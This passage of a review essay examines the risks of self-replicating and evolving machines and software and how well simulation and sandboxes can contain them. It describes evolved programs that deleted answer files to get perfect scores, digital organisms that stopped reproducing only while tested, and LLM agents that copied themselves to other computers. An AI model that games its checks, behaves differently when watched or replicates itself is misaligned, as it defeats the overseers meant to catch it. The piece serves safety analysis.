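Zhu (2025), whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, objects to the timing of the proposed limits. His group took nearly four years to make one mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, while a living cell needs hundreds or thousands of different components. He fears that early restrictions would block useful drugs, and suggests waiting until someone builds an ordinary living cell from its parts. He argues that there would still be time to regulate after that, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. Zhu declares competing interests. His plan would work only if governments could agree on rules quickly once someone had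 built the ordinary cell.

In 2026 policy moved towards prevention. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms. It does not ban privately funded work, since such a ban would need further legislation, and it generally does not restrict purely computational research. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium and that several American funders will not pay for such work, while Britain's research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on possible misuse. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) argues that prevention is the only reliable defence, because the knowledge needed to make these organisms could spread quickly once one exists.

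Mirror bacteria would have a great advantage over robots because they would be copies of organisms that already feed, repair and reproduce themselves, whereas present robots depend on people for motors and chips. Both would have few natural enemies, which could matter a great deal, since experts who agree that mirror bacteria would grow slowly still disagree about whether they would spread.

### Invasive species

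An invader can do great damage without being better than native species everywhere. The brown tree snake is an unremarkable predator in and around New Guinea, but after it reached Guam in the mid-twentieth century it wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator. Adamala and colleagues similarly argue that a mirror bacterium that could invade only a few ecosystems might still cause irreversible harm.

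An invader that leaves its natural enemies behind can spread widely, as the prickly pear cactus did in Australia. By the 1920s it had covered more than 20 million hectares of the country's east. People then introduced a South American moth whose caterpillars eat it, and within about a decade most of the cactus was gone. Robots have no natural enemies, so people would have to remove the machines themselves or build something to hunt them.

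Most species that people carry to new places fail to establish themselves, so a few escaped machines would not necessarily start an invasion. But repeated escapes would make one more likely, and machines that could survive only in deserts or scrapyards might still evolve there and later spread.

### What measurements would settle the question

Competitive exclusion depends on how many copies a machine makes before it breaks down, and that depends on its energy budget. Suppose a 200-kilogram robot has 10 square metres of solar panels. Under Freitas's assumptions of 400 watts of sunlight per square metre, 30 per cent efficiency and eight hours of sun a day, it collects about 35 million joules a day. If each kilogram requires 100 million joules to build, one copy takes about 19 months, even if the robot uses no energy for anything else. A robot that lasted ten years could make six copies.

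Chips and solar cells take much more energy per kilogram to make than plain metal. If they raised the average to a billion joules per kilogram, a robot would need nearly 16 years to copy itself. The robots would then wear out before they could replace themselves, and the population would die out even without competition from plants.

The material budget could be just as restrictive. If the robot contains 10 kilograms of copper and digs ordinary rock, which is about 50 parts per million copper, it has to process at least 200 tonnes of rock for each copy. A robot on a scrapheap would avoid nearly all of that work, so engineers would need a separate budget for each place where a machine might operate.

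Researchers could measure much of this without building a replicator. They could record the energy and time needed to make each component from raw materials, and leave the components outdoors to see how long they last. Biologists can similarly study mirror bacteria indirectly, by growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image food. If the machines could evolve, the measurements would describe only the first generation, because selection would favour descendants that needed less energy or lasted longer. A first generation that fell far short of replacing itself would still be good evidence of safety, since its descendants would have little time to improve before they died out.

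## How well simulation contains evolution, and what it cannot show

People who want artificial evolution to start inside computers expect a simulation to contain the evolving programs and to show what similar machines would do outside. It may do one without the other. A crude model of a robot on a disconnected computer is safe, but it may be almost useless for predicting what real robots would do.

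### Ordinary code is less brittle than Ray thought

Ray was confident that Tierra's programs would not spread because they could run only in a virtual machine, and because he thought ordinary machine code was probably too brittle to evolve. Schulte, Fry and colleagues tested something close to the claim about brittleness in *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012). They randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code in 22 programs, most of them in everyday use, and then ran each program's tests. On average, 36.8 per cent of the changes made no difference to the test results, and even the most fragile program tolerated 21.2 per cent. The results held for assembly instructions, which correspond closely to machine code, as well as for the languages programmers normally write in.

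Suppose a program copied itself with one such change in every copy, and any copy that passed the tests could also copy itself. On average, one in every 1 / 0.368 ≈ 2.7 copies would work, so a program that made three copies would leave a slowly growing line of descendants.

Evolution also needs some changes to be improvements. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 altered versions of each that still passed its tests. For eight of the programs, at least one altered version no longer had the bug, even though the experimenters hadn't selected for fixing it. The experiment shows that ordinary software can absorb far more random damage than is commonly thought. It doesn't fully test Ray's claim, because moving whole instructions around is less disruptive than flipping single bits, and none of the programs copied itself.

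Language models weaken the claim much further, because the changes they make are not random. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, the game whose language Ray had given as his example of brittleness. The researchers gave the model a short manual and a program, and asked for changes that might improve it. Programs the model wrote from scratch beat only 1.7 per cent of 294 human-designed opponents on average. The researchers then ran 1,000 rounds of mutation and selection against each opponent separately. Between them, the evolved programs beat 89 per cent of the opponents.

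Kumar and colleagues note that random mutation would also work in principle, but that most random changes in languages like this produce programs that do nothing useful. Ray was therefore right about the language, but programs written in it can evolve if the mutations are chosen by a method better than chance.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, did the same with Python, a widely used programming language. They evolved a population of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. Each parent examined records of its performance on programming tasks, proposed an improvement, and edited its own code to produce a child. The experimenters discarded children that no longer ran or could no longer edit code. They kept the rest, including poor performers, and chose parents mainly from high scorers with few offspring. After 80 rounds, the best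 agent solved 50 per cent of a standard set of software-repair tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent.

Only the code around the language model evolved in this experiment, such as its editing tools and its routine for trying a task several times, while the model stayed the same. Even so, this code underwent inheritance, variation and selection on ordinary computers. The brittleness of ordinary programs may still keep them from evolving through stray bit flips, but it is no longer a reason to think that they cannot evolve.

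### Virtual machines and sandboxes

The virtual machine has held up better as a barrier. Core War programs are written in an artificial language for an artificial machine, so they cannot run anywhere else, and Kumar and colleagues call this isolation a necessary layer of safety for their research. But the language model that mutates the programs runs outside the virtual machine and can also write ordinary code. The experiment is safe partly because the researchers use the model's output only as Core War programs. In Tierra, mutations were random bit flips, which could not have produced code for the host computer.

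Zhang and colleagues relied on a sandbox, which runs ordinary code but restricts what it can reach. They could not use a virtual machine like Ray's because their agents had to work on real software. They also set time limits, allowed little network access, monitored the changes and recorded every agent's ancestry. They found no sign of harmful behaviour, but a leaked Python agent could run on almost any computer with the right software, whereas a leaked Tierran program would be a harmless file.

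An escaped agent would still need its language model, which the agents in this experiment reached through companies' online services. It would have stopped working when the company cut off its access. The agents depended on these companies much as a robot might depend on people for its processors. Cutting off access would not stop an agent that could carry a model with it.

Sandboxes also fail if the programs inside can access things they shouldn't. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in automatic program repair, in which faulty programs evolved and scored well if their output matched correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, though they were plainly still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the scoring software gave full marks to every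 program when it found no file to compare. Access to the files was enough for this to happen, without a language model or any intent to cheat. Ray's advice to restrict the devices available to evolving programs should therefore cover files and network connections as well as factory valves.

Two developments make it harder to decide when containment should begin and end. Ray wanted researchers to move their work into special facilities as a technology approached self-replication, but replicators may appear without anyone writing one. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts an experiment in which short programs in a minimal language modified one another until self-copying programs emerged. Programs may also keep changing after release, although people who want to evolve them safely and then release them assume that evolution stops first. *Self-Improvements in Modern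 Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that keeps changing its own tools while it works on a task, so an agent that inspectors approved could be different a week later.

### AI agents that copy themselves

Some AI agents can now copy themselves to other computers. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could produce a separate, running copy of themselves on another device. The success rate rose from 10 to 70 per cent as model size increased from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. All the models dated from January 2025 or earlier, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

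*SOCK* (2025), a standard test of self-copying, reports that eight models succeeded in 65 per cent of model-task pairings. The test also counts copying a file within one computer, which is considerably easier than copying to another, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that models copied themselves from machine to machine in a chain on an isolated test network.

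These agents replicate themselves but do not evolve. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica", including the model, its software and whatever it needs to run. Pan and colleagues also require the copy to have the same functions as the original. Perfect copies could still overload computers and be hard to remove. The evolving coding agents, by contrast, inherited variations, and people selected among them, but the agents did not spread to new machines.

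None of these experiments combined self-editing with self-copying, though they use similar components. An agent that could do both could pass its edits to its copies. If some edits helped the copies spread or avoid removal, the population would evolve without an experimenter. The agents would need computers powerful enough to run their models, but Pan and colleagues found that models small enough for a personal computer could copy themselves. Such a population would have higher closure than any robot yet built, because people have already made and connected the computers it would live on.

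A virtual machine works well for containing simple simulated creatures that can only run, compete and copy themselves inside it. But if the evolving robots' controllers, or the software that mutates them, can write programs and use a network, the virtual machine may not contain them, and researchers need the kind of security used against skilled intruders.

### Evolution on the open web

Some artificial-life researchers have considered giving up this containment. According to *More Recent Developments*, Taylor, Auerbach and others suggested in 2016 that standard web technology could give evolving software agents a persistent environment where they might thrive "in the wild". The agents would live mainly in the browsers of people who visited a website, and a central server would only pass them from one browser to another. In a small prototype, simple creatures that competed for food in one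 person's browser could already move to another person's.

Ray's network plan also used volunteers' computers, but it kept the programs inside a private virtual network. The web proposal would rely on the browser, which normally prevents a page's code from interfering with the rest of the computer, so a creature could not easily damage its host. But nobody would know where all the creatures were or be able to switch them all off. Closing the server would stop migration but would not remove the creatures already stored on people's machines.

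The proposers wrote that researchers must first deal fully with the danger of agents evolving out of control. That condition seemed easier to meet in 2016, when the agents were simple creatures in a two-dimensional arena, than it does now that programs can edit and copy themselves.

### The reality gap

A perfectly contained simulation can still be inaccurate. The reality gap is the difference between how a design behaves in simulation and how it behaves when built. Some gap is unavoidable, because a simulator has to leave some things out and approximate the rest. It may treat the ground as perfectly flat, ignore wear in a motor, or calculate positions only a hundred times a second.

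Evolution makes the gap worse, because selection favours any design that gains from an error in the simulator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a simulator correctly predicts the speed of 9,999 robot designs in 10,000 and greatly exaggerates the speed of the other one. An engineer who builds and tests 100 randomly chosen designs has a 1 per cent chance of finding the error. An evolutionary run that tries 30,000 designs will produce about three with exaggerated speeds, and will breed from them because they appear so fast. The simulator could therefore pass an ordinary accuracy check and still be wrong about the design that evolution selects.

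Lehman and colleagues collected many cases of this. In one, Nick Cheney and others evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by taking longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, and with the longer steps, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and pushed them out. The repeated pushes added energy that had no physical source, making the robots vibrate and slide rapidly along the ground.

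A robot like that would probably do nothing if someone built it, so this error is harmless. In 1997 Robert Feldt found a worse one while evolving software to stop aircraft as they landed on a carrier. The software controlled the brakes on a cable that caught the plane, and it scored well if it stopped the plane without putting too much force on it, the cable or the pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores evolved almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress in a landing that would presumably have wrecked the aircraft.

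This is a serious problem for a simulated safety test because the measure of danger itself failed. If researchers selected robots for low simulated force on nearby people, they might get gentle robots or robots that exploited an error in the force calculation, and the scores would look the same in both cases. Feldt became suspicious because the results came too easily, but an error that helped only a little might go unnoticed.

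Physical evolution can also make use of things that a simulator leaves out. Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a real, reconfigurable chip to distinguish a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, one circuit did this perfectly, but only at the temperature of the laboratory and with the help of peculiarities in that particular chip. It performed worse when he disabled parts of the chip that had no connection to the main circuit, apparently because they had been influencing it through some subtle electromagnetic effect. In an ordinary simulation of the chip, those parts would have had no effect on the circuit.

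Thompson's result suggests that a simulator can include a physical effect only if somebody thinks of it, a limit that better programming can reduce but not remove. Researchers might simulate a population of robots with no radios and conclude that the robots could not signal to one another through a wall. Real robots might evolve to do so using vibrations or interference from their motors.

The collection is good evidence that a simulation can mislead in these ways, but it does not show how common these surprises are. Its organisers asked researchers for striking stories and chose the best from 90 submissions, so experiments that went as expected are missing. However, the organisers also say that researchers usually fix such errors without reporting them.

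### Organisms that passed the test and behaved differently afterwards

A simulated test can also fail even when the simulator has no errors. Charles Ofria, who works with self-copying digital organisms, wanted to stop a population from evolving faster reproduction so that he could study something else. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment, and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The population's reproduction rate stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

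Ofria had given the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved to respond to those inputs by not reproducing, so they passed the test and then reproduced quickly when they returned to the main population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to playing dead in front of a predator. The organisms had no understanding of the test, but only those that happened to stop reproducing during it survived.

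He then made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones, which helped but did not solve the problem. Organisms could reproduce faster by performing certain tasks, and some now performed them at random, only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing a test. More tests would catch it, but they would also favour organisms that performed the tasks less often. One that performed them 5 per cent of the time would still have about a 60 per cent chance of passing ten independent tests.

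The nursery tests proposed for the EvoSphere have the same weakness. It matters less if evolution happens entirely in simulation and people then build the winner once, because no ancestor of that robot gained anything by behaving differently outside simulation. But some projects, such as Autonomous Robot Evolution, mix virtual and physical parents in one population. In such a population, a line of robots that looked harmless in simulation but multiplied rapidly in the real arena could spread.

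Ofria eventually succeeded by watching the organisms in their normal environment and removing any that reproduced faster than their ancestors. This suggests that people should keep monitoring machines after release, however well the machines did in tests. Monitoring was easy for Ofria because he could measure every organism and delete it instantly, but people could not measure every robot in a forest or remove one instantly.

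### Rare dangers and changed conditions

In a 2019 analysis of evolutionary computation and AI safety, Lehman describes two ways a simulation with good physics may still miss a danger. It may never produce the rare situation in which a robot does harm, or real-world conditions may change after the robot leaves the simulation.

If a robot goes through 10,000 independent simulated trials without an accident, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the true accident rate is below 3 in 10,000. Even with a rate that low, 1,000 robots that each did the equivalent of one trial a day could have an accident every three or four days. The estimate also assumes that the simulated trials resemble real life, which they often do not. Lehman points out that most simulated worlds in evolutionary robotics contain little more than walls and the objects a task requires. A robot in such a world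 has no people to hurt or vases to break.

Lehman notes that researchers often test robots in the same surroundings in which they evolved, so they learn little about how the robots would behave elsewhere. Such tests can be misleading. In Core War, a program that evolved against one opponent could defeat or draw with only about 28 per cent of human-designed programs on average. When Kumar and colleagues evolved each new program against a growing list of earlier winners, the programs became steadily better against opponents they had never met. Variety in simulation therefore helps, but it also produces more capable programs, which safety researchers may not always want.

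Evolving robots directly in the physical world would avoid the reality gap but lose the protection that simulation provides. Lehman points out that a safe parent may have an unsafe child, since an arbitrary mutation can turn a steady walk into a fall. Every generation brings new risks, so expensive human supervision may be needed throughout.

The hardest task is forecasting whether a population would spread outdoors. The energy needed to make a copy can determine whether the population grows or dies out, as with the hypothetical 200-kilogram solar robot. In a simulation, the programmer sets that energy requirement, and the result would depend on the value chosen.

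A long simulation run in which nothing new evolves would also be weak evidence that the machines are safe to release. *More Recent Developments* reports that every artificial evolutionary system so far has settled down after an initial burst of activity and produced no further innovations. A simulated population may stop producing new behaviour because the simulated world has run out of opportunities, while a forest or a city might keep providing them.

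### Tests that could narrow the gap

A simulation is better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If a safeguard fails in a realistic simulation, engineers have a reason to redesign it, even if they are unsure how often it would fail in the real world. Lehman and colleagues describe a robot arm whose gripper the experimenters had disabled so that it could not open. The arm evolved a way to hit a box so that the box forced the gripper's fingers apart and lodged between them. Engineers who planned to make a robot safe by disabling a part could learn from such a simulation, before building the robot, that it might find a way around the change.

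Simulation is also quite reliable for testing safeguards that are computer programs, because their logic will be the same in the real machine. Engineers can run a generation counter or an error-correcting code through billions of artificial faults and find out whether two faults together defeat it. But they have to use hardware to measure how often radiation or a worn component will cause those faults.

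Lehman proposes making simulations more demanding by adding hazards such as deep holes and fragile objects, reserving some environments for testing, generating new ones automatically, changing the mixture over time and counting catastrophic failures. Lehman also proposes evolving situations that make a robot fail. Ofria's experience suggests that researchers should never use the final test to choose parents, because it stops being an independent check once they have bred from the robots that pass it. Running the winners in a second simulator, written by different people, would also expose designs that depended on an error in the first.

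The next stage would be to build a few of the designs, leaving out any means of reproducing. Before switching them on, researchers could write down what the simulator predicted and how large an error they would accept. They should build some ordinary designs as well as the winners, because if the simulator is accurate for the ordinary ones and wrong for the winners, the winners probably evolved to exploit an error in it. Antoine Cully and colleagues successfully combined simulation with physical trials. They evolved a large collection of ways for a six-legged robot to walk in simulation, and within two minutes of being damaged, the real robot used the collection to find one that worked. A safety test is harder because it has to find every dangerous behaviour that matters, not just one good way of walking.

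If the predictions held up, researchers could let a small physical population evolve in an enclosure, with people supplying essential parts and a separate facility building the robots. They would learn how far physical evolution departed from the simulation. Measuring how long the parts last outdoors, and how much energy and time it takes to make them, would provide a check that did not depend on the simulator.

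These tests would not cover machines that find their own parts, build their own offspring and evolve outdoors, all at once. Each stage leaves out at least one of those abilities for safety, and the dangerous behaviour might appear only when they are combined. Researchers could combine them in a large enclosure, but if it held enough materials for the machines to thrive, they might be able to escape.

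## How seriously artificial-life researchers take the risk

The founders of artificial life took the risk seriously in their writing. They warned that evolving machines could be a disaster for the living world, and wanted people to think about this before anyone built one. They were much vaguer about what researchers should do. Most of the detailed proposals for controlling physical replicators came from neighbouring fields, chiefly space engineering, nanotechnology and robot evolution.

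### Farmer and Belin's forecast

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann asked the speakers at a symposium for his 60th birthday where their work would lead in 50 to 100 years, and what people should be thinking about but were not. Farmer and Belin answered that evolving artificial organisms would emerge within that time. That period runs from 2041 to 2091, counting from their paper's publication in 1991.

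The range of years matches Gell-Mann's question, but they also had an argument about timing. They estimated the human brain's processing power from the number of its neurons and how fast each one switches:

10^10 neurons × 100 bits per second = 10^12 bits per second

Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every 20 years, so they expected computers to match the brain by about 2025. If their estimate of the brain's computing power was a thousand times too low, the date would be only 20 years later. They found software harder to predict. Artificial life in computers would need programs that could learn from experience, pursue goals in unclear surroundings and write other programs.

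Computers have largely met these conditions. A single graphics card now performs well over 10^12 operations a second, and coding agents can edit their own code, but neither development helps a robot make a motor. Farmer and Belin's forecast covered computer viruses and genetically engineered organisms as well as robots, so it could come true while physical replicators were still far off. They claimed that the effects of artificial life in general could exceed those of nuclear weapons, but *The Next Evolution* cites this as a claim about physical evolving replicators.

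Farmer and Belin thought economic incentives would bring artificial life about whether or not scientists studied it. They worried most about military uses. They described Stanisław Lem's novel *Fiasco*, in which two sides in an arms race fill the space around their planet with satellite weapons. Because material is hard to lift into space, the builders make the satellites self-reproducing, and these evolve into a hostile ecology that the planet's inhabitants can no longer control. Farmer and Belin feared that people might be unable to dismantle real machines of this kind even if everyone agreed to, and hoped for treaties before anyone built them.

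Yet they also wrote that shunning artificial life without deeper thought would show "a shallow anthropocentrism", and they imagined successors far wiser than people. They said they were being deliberately provocative. The only specific new controls they proposed were treaties on weapons, so their paper is better evidence that the founders saw the danger than that they had a plan for it.

### An early norm of containment

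Farmer and Belin also reported that all responsible researchers in artificial life contained their programs. Their example was VENUS, a version of the game Core War in which the competing programs could mutate. Each memory location received a steady supply of "resources", and a program could run only where there were enough. Because the programs depended on this specialised environment, they could not escape into the computer's operating system.

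The shared norm of containment is encouraging, but it was new and required little sacrifice. As late as October 1989, Ray was planning to release evolving programs into the memory of a real computer, and Farmer and Belin's text was in circulation by early 1990. Researchers also had scientific reasons to use a simulated computer. The norm is therefore weak evidence of what they would have given up for safety. Ray's later network project is better evidence, because its supporters paid an outside security expert to examine it.

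The norm also applied only to people who accepted it. Farmer and Belin thought someone would probably create a computer virus that could evolve far beyond its original form, and most virus writers were not artificial-life researchers.

### Langton on responsibility

Chris Langton organised the 1987 workshop at Los Alamos that the field grew out of. He left it unsure whether the power to extinguish life or the power to create it placed the larger burden on people. He also asked how anyone could justify creating life inside a computer and then ending it by stopping the program.

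Langton (1996), then editor of the journal *Artificial Life*, wrote more specifically about robots in *A Dynamical Pattern*. He imagined machines that survived on their own, refined their own materials and built offspring with enough variation to start evolving lineages. He warned that we would have "no way of predicting their future", or how the machines' descendants would interact with ours. He thought there were "quite a few issues" to address before starting such a process.

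His doubts about prediction came from experience with software. Populations of competing programs typically formed a stable ecology, which eventually collapsed and gave way to another. The programs' environment consisted largely of other programs, so it changed as they evolved. Weather, wear and people would further complicate predictions about a population of robots.

Langton did not list the issues he had in mind or say who should settle them. He gave no firm date, allowing for ten, a hundred or a thousand years. When a reporter asked how he would feel about his children living among a lot of artificial life, Langton asked whether the reporter meant his biological children or "the artifactual children of my mind". He evidently saw the machines as a kind of offspring as well as a possible danger, much as Moravec did.

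### Ethics among the open problems

*Open Problems in Artificial Life* (Bedau and colleagues, 2000) lists 14 problems that came out of a round-table discussion at the field's seventh conference. The last is to establish ethical principles. The list is arranged by subject, so this position does not show that Bedau and colleagues thought the problem least important.

The first ethical concern they discuss is harm to the biosphere. They warn that engineered systems that multiply and evolve by themselves could change it rapidly and irreversibly, with effects that are hard to assess. They ask whether anyone has the right to introduce such systems to solve an immediate problem. They also worry about evolving programs on the internet, how new forms of life are treated, and conflicts of interest when artificial-life research has military or commercial uses.

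The twelfth problem deals with the same possibility in a very different tone. Bedau and colleagues write that many people think it is only a matter of time before artificial life produces machines that are intelligent, reproduce, set their own goals and evolve autonomously. If such machines became established in the natural world, they would be central to the next major transition in evolution, comparable to the origin of many-celled life or of language. The researchers' task is to predict and explain the machines' role. Bedau and colleagues do not discuss here whether to prevent such a transition.

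Artificial-life researchers, unlike people who study earthquakes, might help to cause the event they study. Scientists can study a danger without welcoming it, but someone working on the twelfth problem could make progress by bringing the transition closer. This makes it harder to justify separating the two problems.

The ninth problem, how well people can predict the evolutionary effects of altering organisms and ecosystems, has the most practical value for safety. Bedau and colleagues expected progress on it to influence guidelines for such interventions. One of their questions is whether making an organism more useful makes it less able to survive. If machines had this trade-off, selection would tend to make them less useful to people. Researchers could look for it in software long before anyone built a physical replicator.

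### Duties to digital creatures

Some who took up the ethical problem were more concerned about the artificial creatures than about the people they might harm. Thiel, Bergmann and Grey wrote in *A Case for Investigating the Ethics of Artificial Life* that nobody was researching how to deal with the ethical issues of creating intelligent, self-aware digital life. The problem they chose from the list of 14 was the responsible treatment of new life forms. They discussed whether a digital creature could suffer, and whether people who create a world owe its inhabitants protection from unnecessary suffering.

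They also asked whether researchers have a duty to avoid work that might produce humanity's successors and lead to human extinction, but set the question aside. An anonymous reviewer had told them there was a pressing need to consider how to weigh the costs and benefits of artificial-life research.

*Implications of Creation* also discusses the moral issues that living systems inside computers would raise and the moral role of the scientists who make them. Its stated purpose is to stimulate questions rather than resolve them.

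These are individual works, and a systematic count of the field's papers would be better evidence of where its attention has gone. But they show that people wrote about problems even when they were remote. Thiel and colleagues admitted that their questions might seem "speculative in the extreme", and a digital creature that could suffer was hardly closer to existence than a robot that could build another robot.

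Some researchers have also considered safety in software. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) connects the safety of AI systems that keep innovating with artificial life's long study of open-ended evolution, which never stops producing new things. *More Recent Developments* describes artificial-life researchers as keen to "unleash the creative power" of biological evolution. They have had little practical reason to study how to stop evolution, because for decades their usual difficulty has been that it stops too soon.

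### What the builders of robots have done

A few people have done much of the work on controlling physical evolution. Eiben helped write the 2011 paper that proposed a kill switch, the 2019 papers on the robot fabricator and the lunar machines, and the 2021 paper on ethics. Ellery has continued the lunar work, and Taylor and Dorin have written the field's history. Members of such a small group may share blind spots, and few others have tested their proposals.

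Autonomous Robot Evolution is unusual among robot-building projects in choosing a central fabricator partly for safety. The project gave up little by doing so at the time, because nobody yet knew how to build robots that make their own offspring. Other builders, such as Lipson and Iida, have mostly offered reassurance. Bongard wanted researchers to learn how to control replication, but he was talking about xenobots.

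### The historians' judgement

In *The Next Evolution*, Taylor and Dorin write that even the simplest physical evolving replicators might threaten humanity's existence, before evolving any complex or intelligent behaviour. Their warning is about how much harm such machines could do if someone built them, and they consider large replicators of this kind the least likely to appear soon.

Their argument about harm includes a comparison with invasive species. An invasive plant or animal shares its basic biochemistry with the species it displaces, but a machine would have no common ancestry with either. This makes its effects harder to predict, though not necessarily worse, since a metal robot, for example, could not infect anyone.

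They expect the most significant near-term progress in physical replication to come from molecular systems, because tiny replicators can get energy and raw materials more easily than large ones. They expect more work over several decades on large machines that manufacture goods in space, if someone funds it. They expect large evolving machines to come last, and describe the obstacles as immense but not completely insurmountable.

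They put large evolving machines last because the machines would be hard to design, would cost a lot compared with their short-term benefits, and would be dangerous to operate. The danger makes the machines less likely to be built only if builders worry about it. If researchers stopped worrying because the machines seemed unlikely, this reason for expecting them not to be built would be weaker.

Taylor and Dorin regard malicious or runaway software as the most pressing near-term risk. They warn against assuming that programs can do only virtual harm, and cite Stuxnet, a computer worm believed to have damaged equipment at Iranian nuclear facilities. Stuxnet spread by copying itself, but people had designed it to do that damage. The case supports Ray's advice about restricting the equipment that programs can control, but it is little evidence of whether harmful programs would evolve without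 a designer.

### Rules proposed from outside the field

People outside artificial life have asked for stricter controls than most of its founders did. A 2016 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee warned that self-replicating robots, especially microscopic ones, might be hard to control and dangerous to people and the environment. *More Recent Developments* quotes the study's conclusion that the danger required "strict external control of research activities". Outsiders would oversee the research itself, before anyone had a machine to release.

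In a 2017 report on robotics, another parliamentary committee, the civil liberties committee, wanted "robust conceptual laws or principles" for robots and AI, including any that might learn by themselves or evolve to modify themselves. A regulator who dealt separately with copying, the subject of the first passage, and change, the subject of this one, might miss the danger of machines that do both.

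The Asilomar AI Principles came from a meeting of leading AI researchers in 2017, organised by the Future of Life Institute. Under Principle 22, AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". More than 3,800 researchers and other supporters had signed the principles by the time Taylor and Dorin wrote their history.

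The principle would clearly cover intelligent lunar factories that doubled in number every few months. It might not cover a population of robots built by one slow fabricator, because neither their quality nor their number would increase rapidly. It would not cover a replicator that engineers created by accident, perhaps by automating one more step of a factory, because nobody would have designed it to copy itself. The principle also does not specify the control measures or who should enforce them.

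The committee's study, the Asilomar principle and the Foresight Institute's guidelines on replicators are not legally binding. General laws on negligence and dangerous products can still apply to self-replicating machines. But these laws rely heavily on compensation and product recalls, which work badly once a machine has begun to multiply outdoors, because its maker might be unable to find every copy or pay for the damage. A law designed for replicators would therefore need to require permission before anyone completed one, and to define how close to full closure a machine could come without that permission.

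Governments can act before a replicator exists, as the United States did in 2026 when it banned federal funding for creating mirror-image organisms.

### Why so much remains unsettled

Artificial-life researchers may have left these questions open because the danger is remote, because most of their work is in software, or because they have neglected the subject. The first reason is a good explanation for why most robot laboratories lack safeguards, since their machines cannot reproduce by themselves.

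The field's focus on software also explains much of its apparent inattention to the risk. *The Next Evolution* reports that software is by far the most active area of research on self-replicators, and a scientist who evolves programs has no reason to design a birth clinic for robots. Researchers have also tended to take precautions when they had something to contain. Ray limited what his network programs could send, and the researchers who recently evolved coding agents ran them in a sandbox. These precautions suggest that the field has not simply been careless.

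Neglect is the better explanation for unanswered questions that researchers could have tackled without any hardware. One such question, which Ray left open, is how close a machine can come to self-replication before it needs containment. The 2000 list called for ethical principles. Two decades later, when Taylor and Dorin described efforts to manage the risk, they pointed mainly to government reports and to institutes concerned with nanotechnology, AI or threats to human survival, and mentioned no set of principles from artificial-life researchers.

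Taylor and Dorin suggest that software replicators could be used to test measures meant to stop physical replicators from evolving. Artificial-life researchers are unusually well placed to run such tests, since they already have populations of self-copying programs and know how selection gets around obstacles.

The evidence therefore suggests that researchers have no physical safeguards because the risk is remote and the field focuses on software, and that they have not agreed when to introduce safeguards because they have neglected the question. Working without safeguards is reasonable while robots depend on people for their parts. The lack of an agreed threshold is harder to defend, because a laboratory close to removing that dependence would have a strong interest in deciding that it had not yet reached the threshold.
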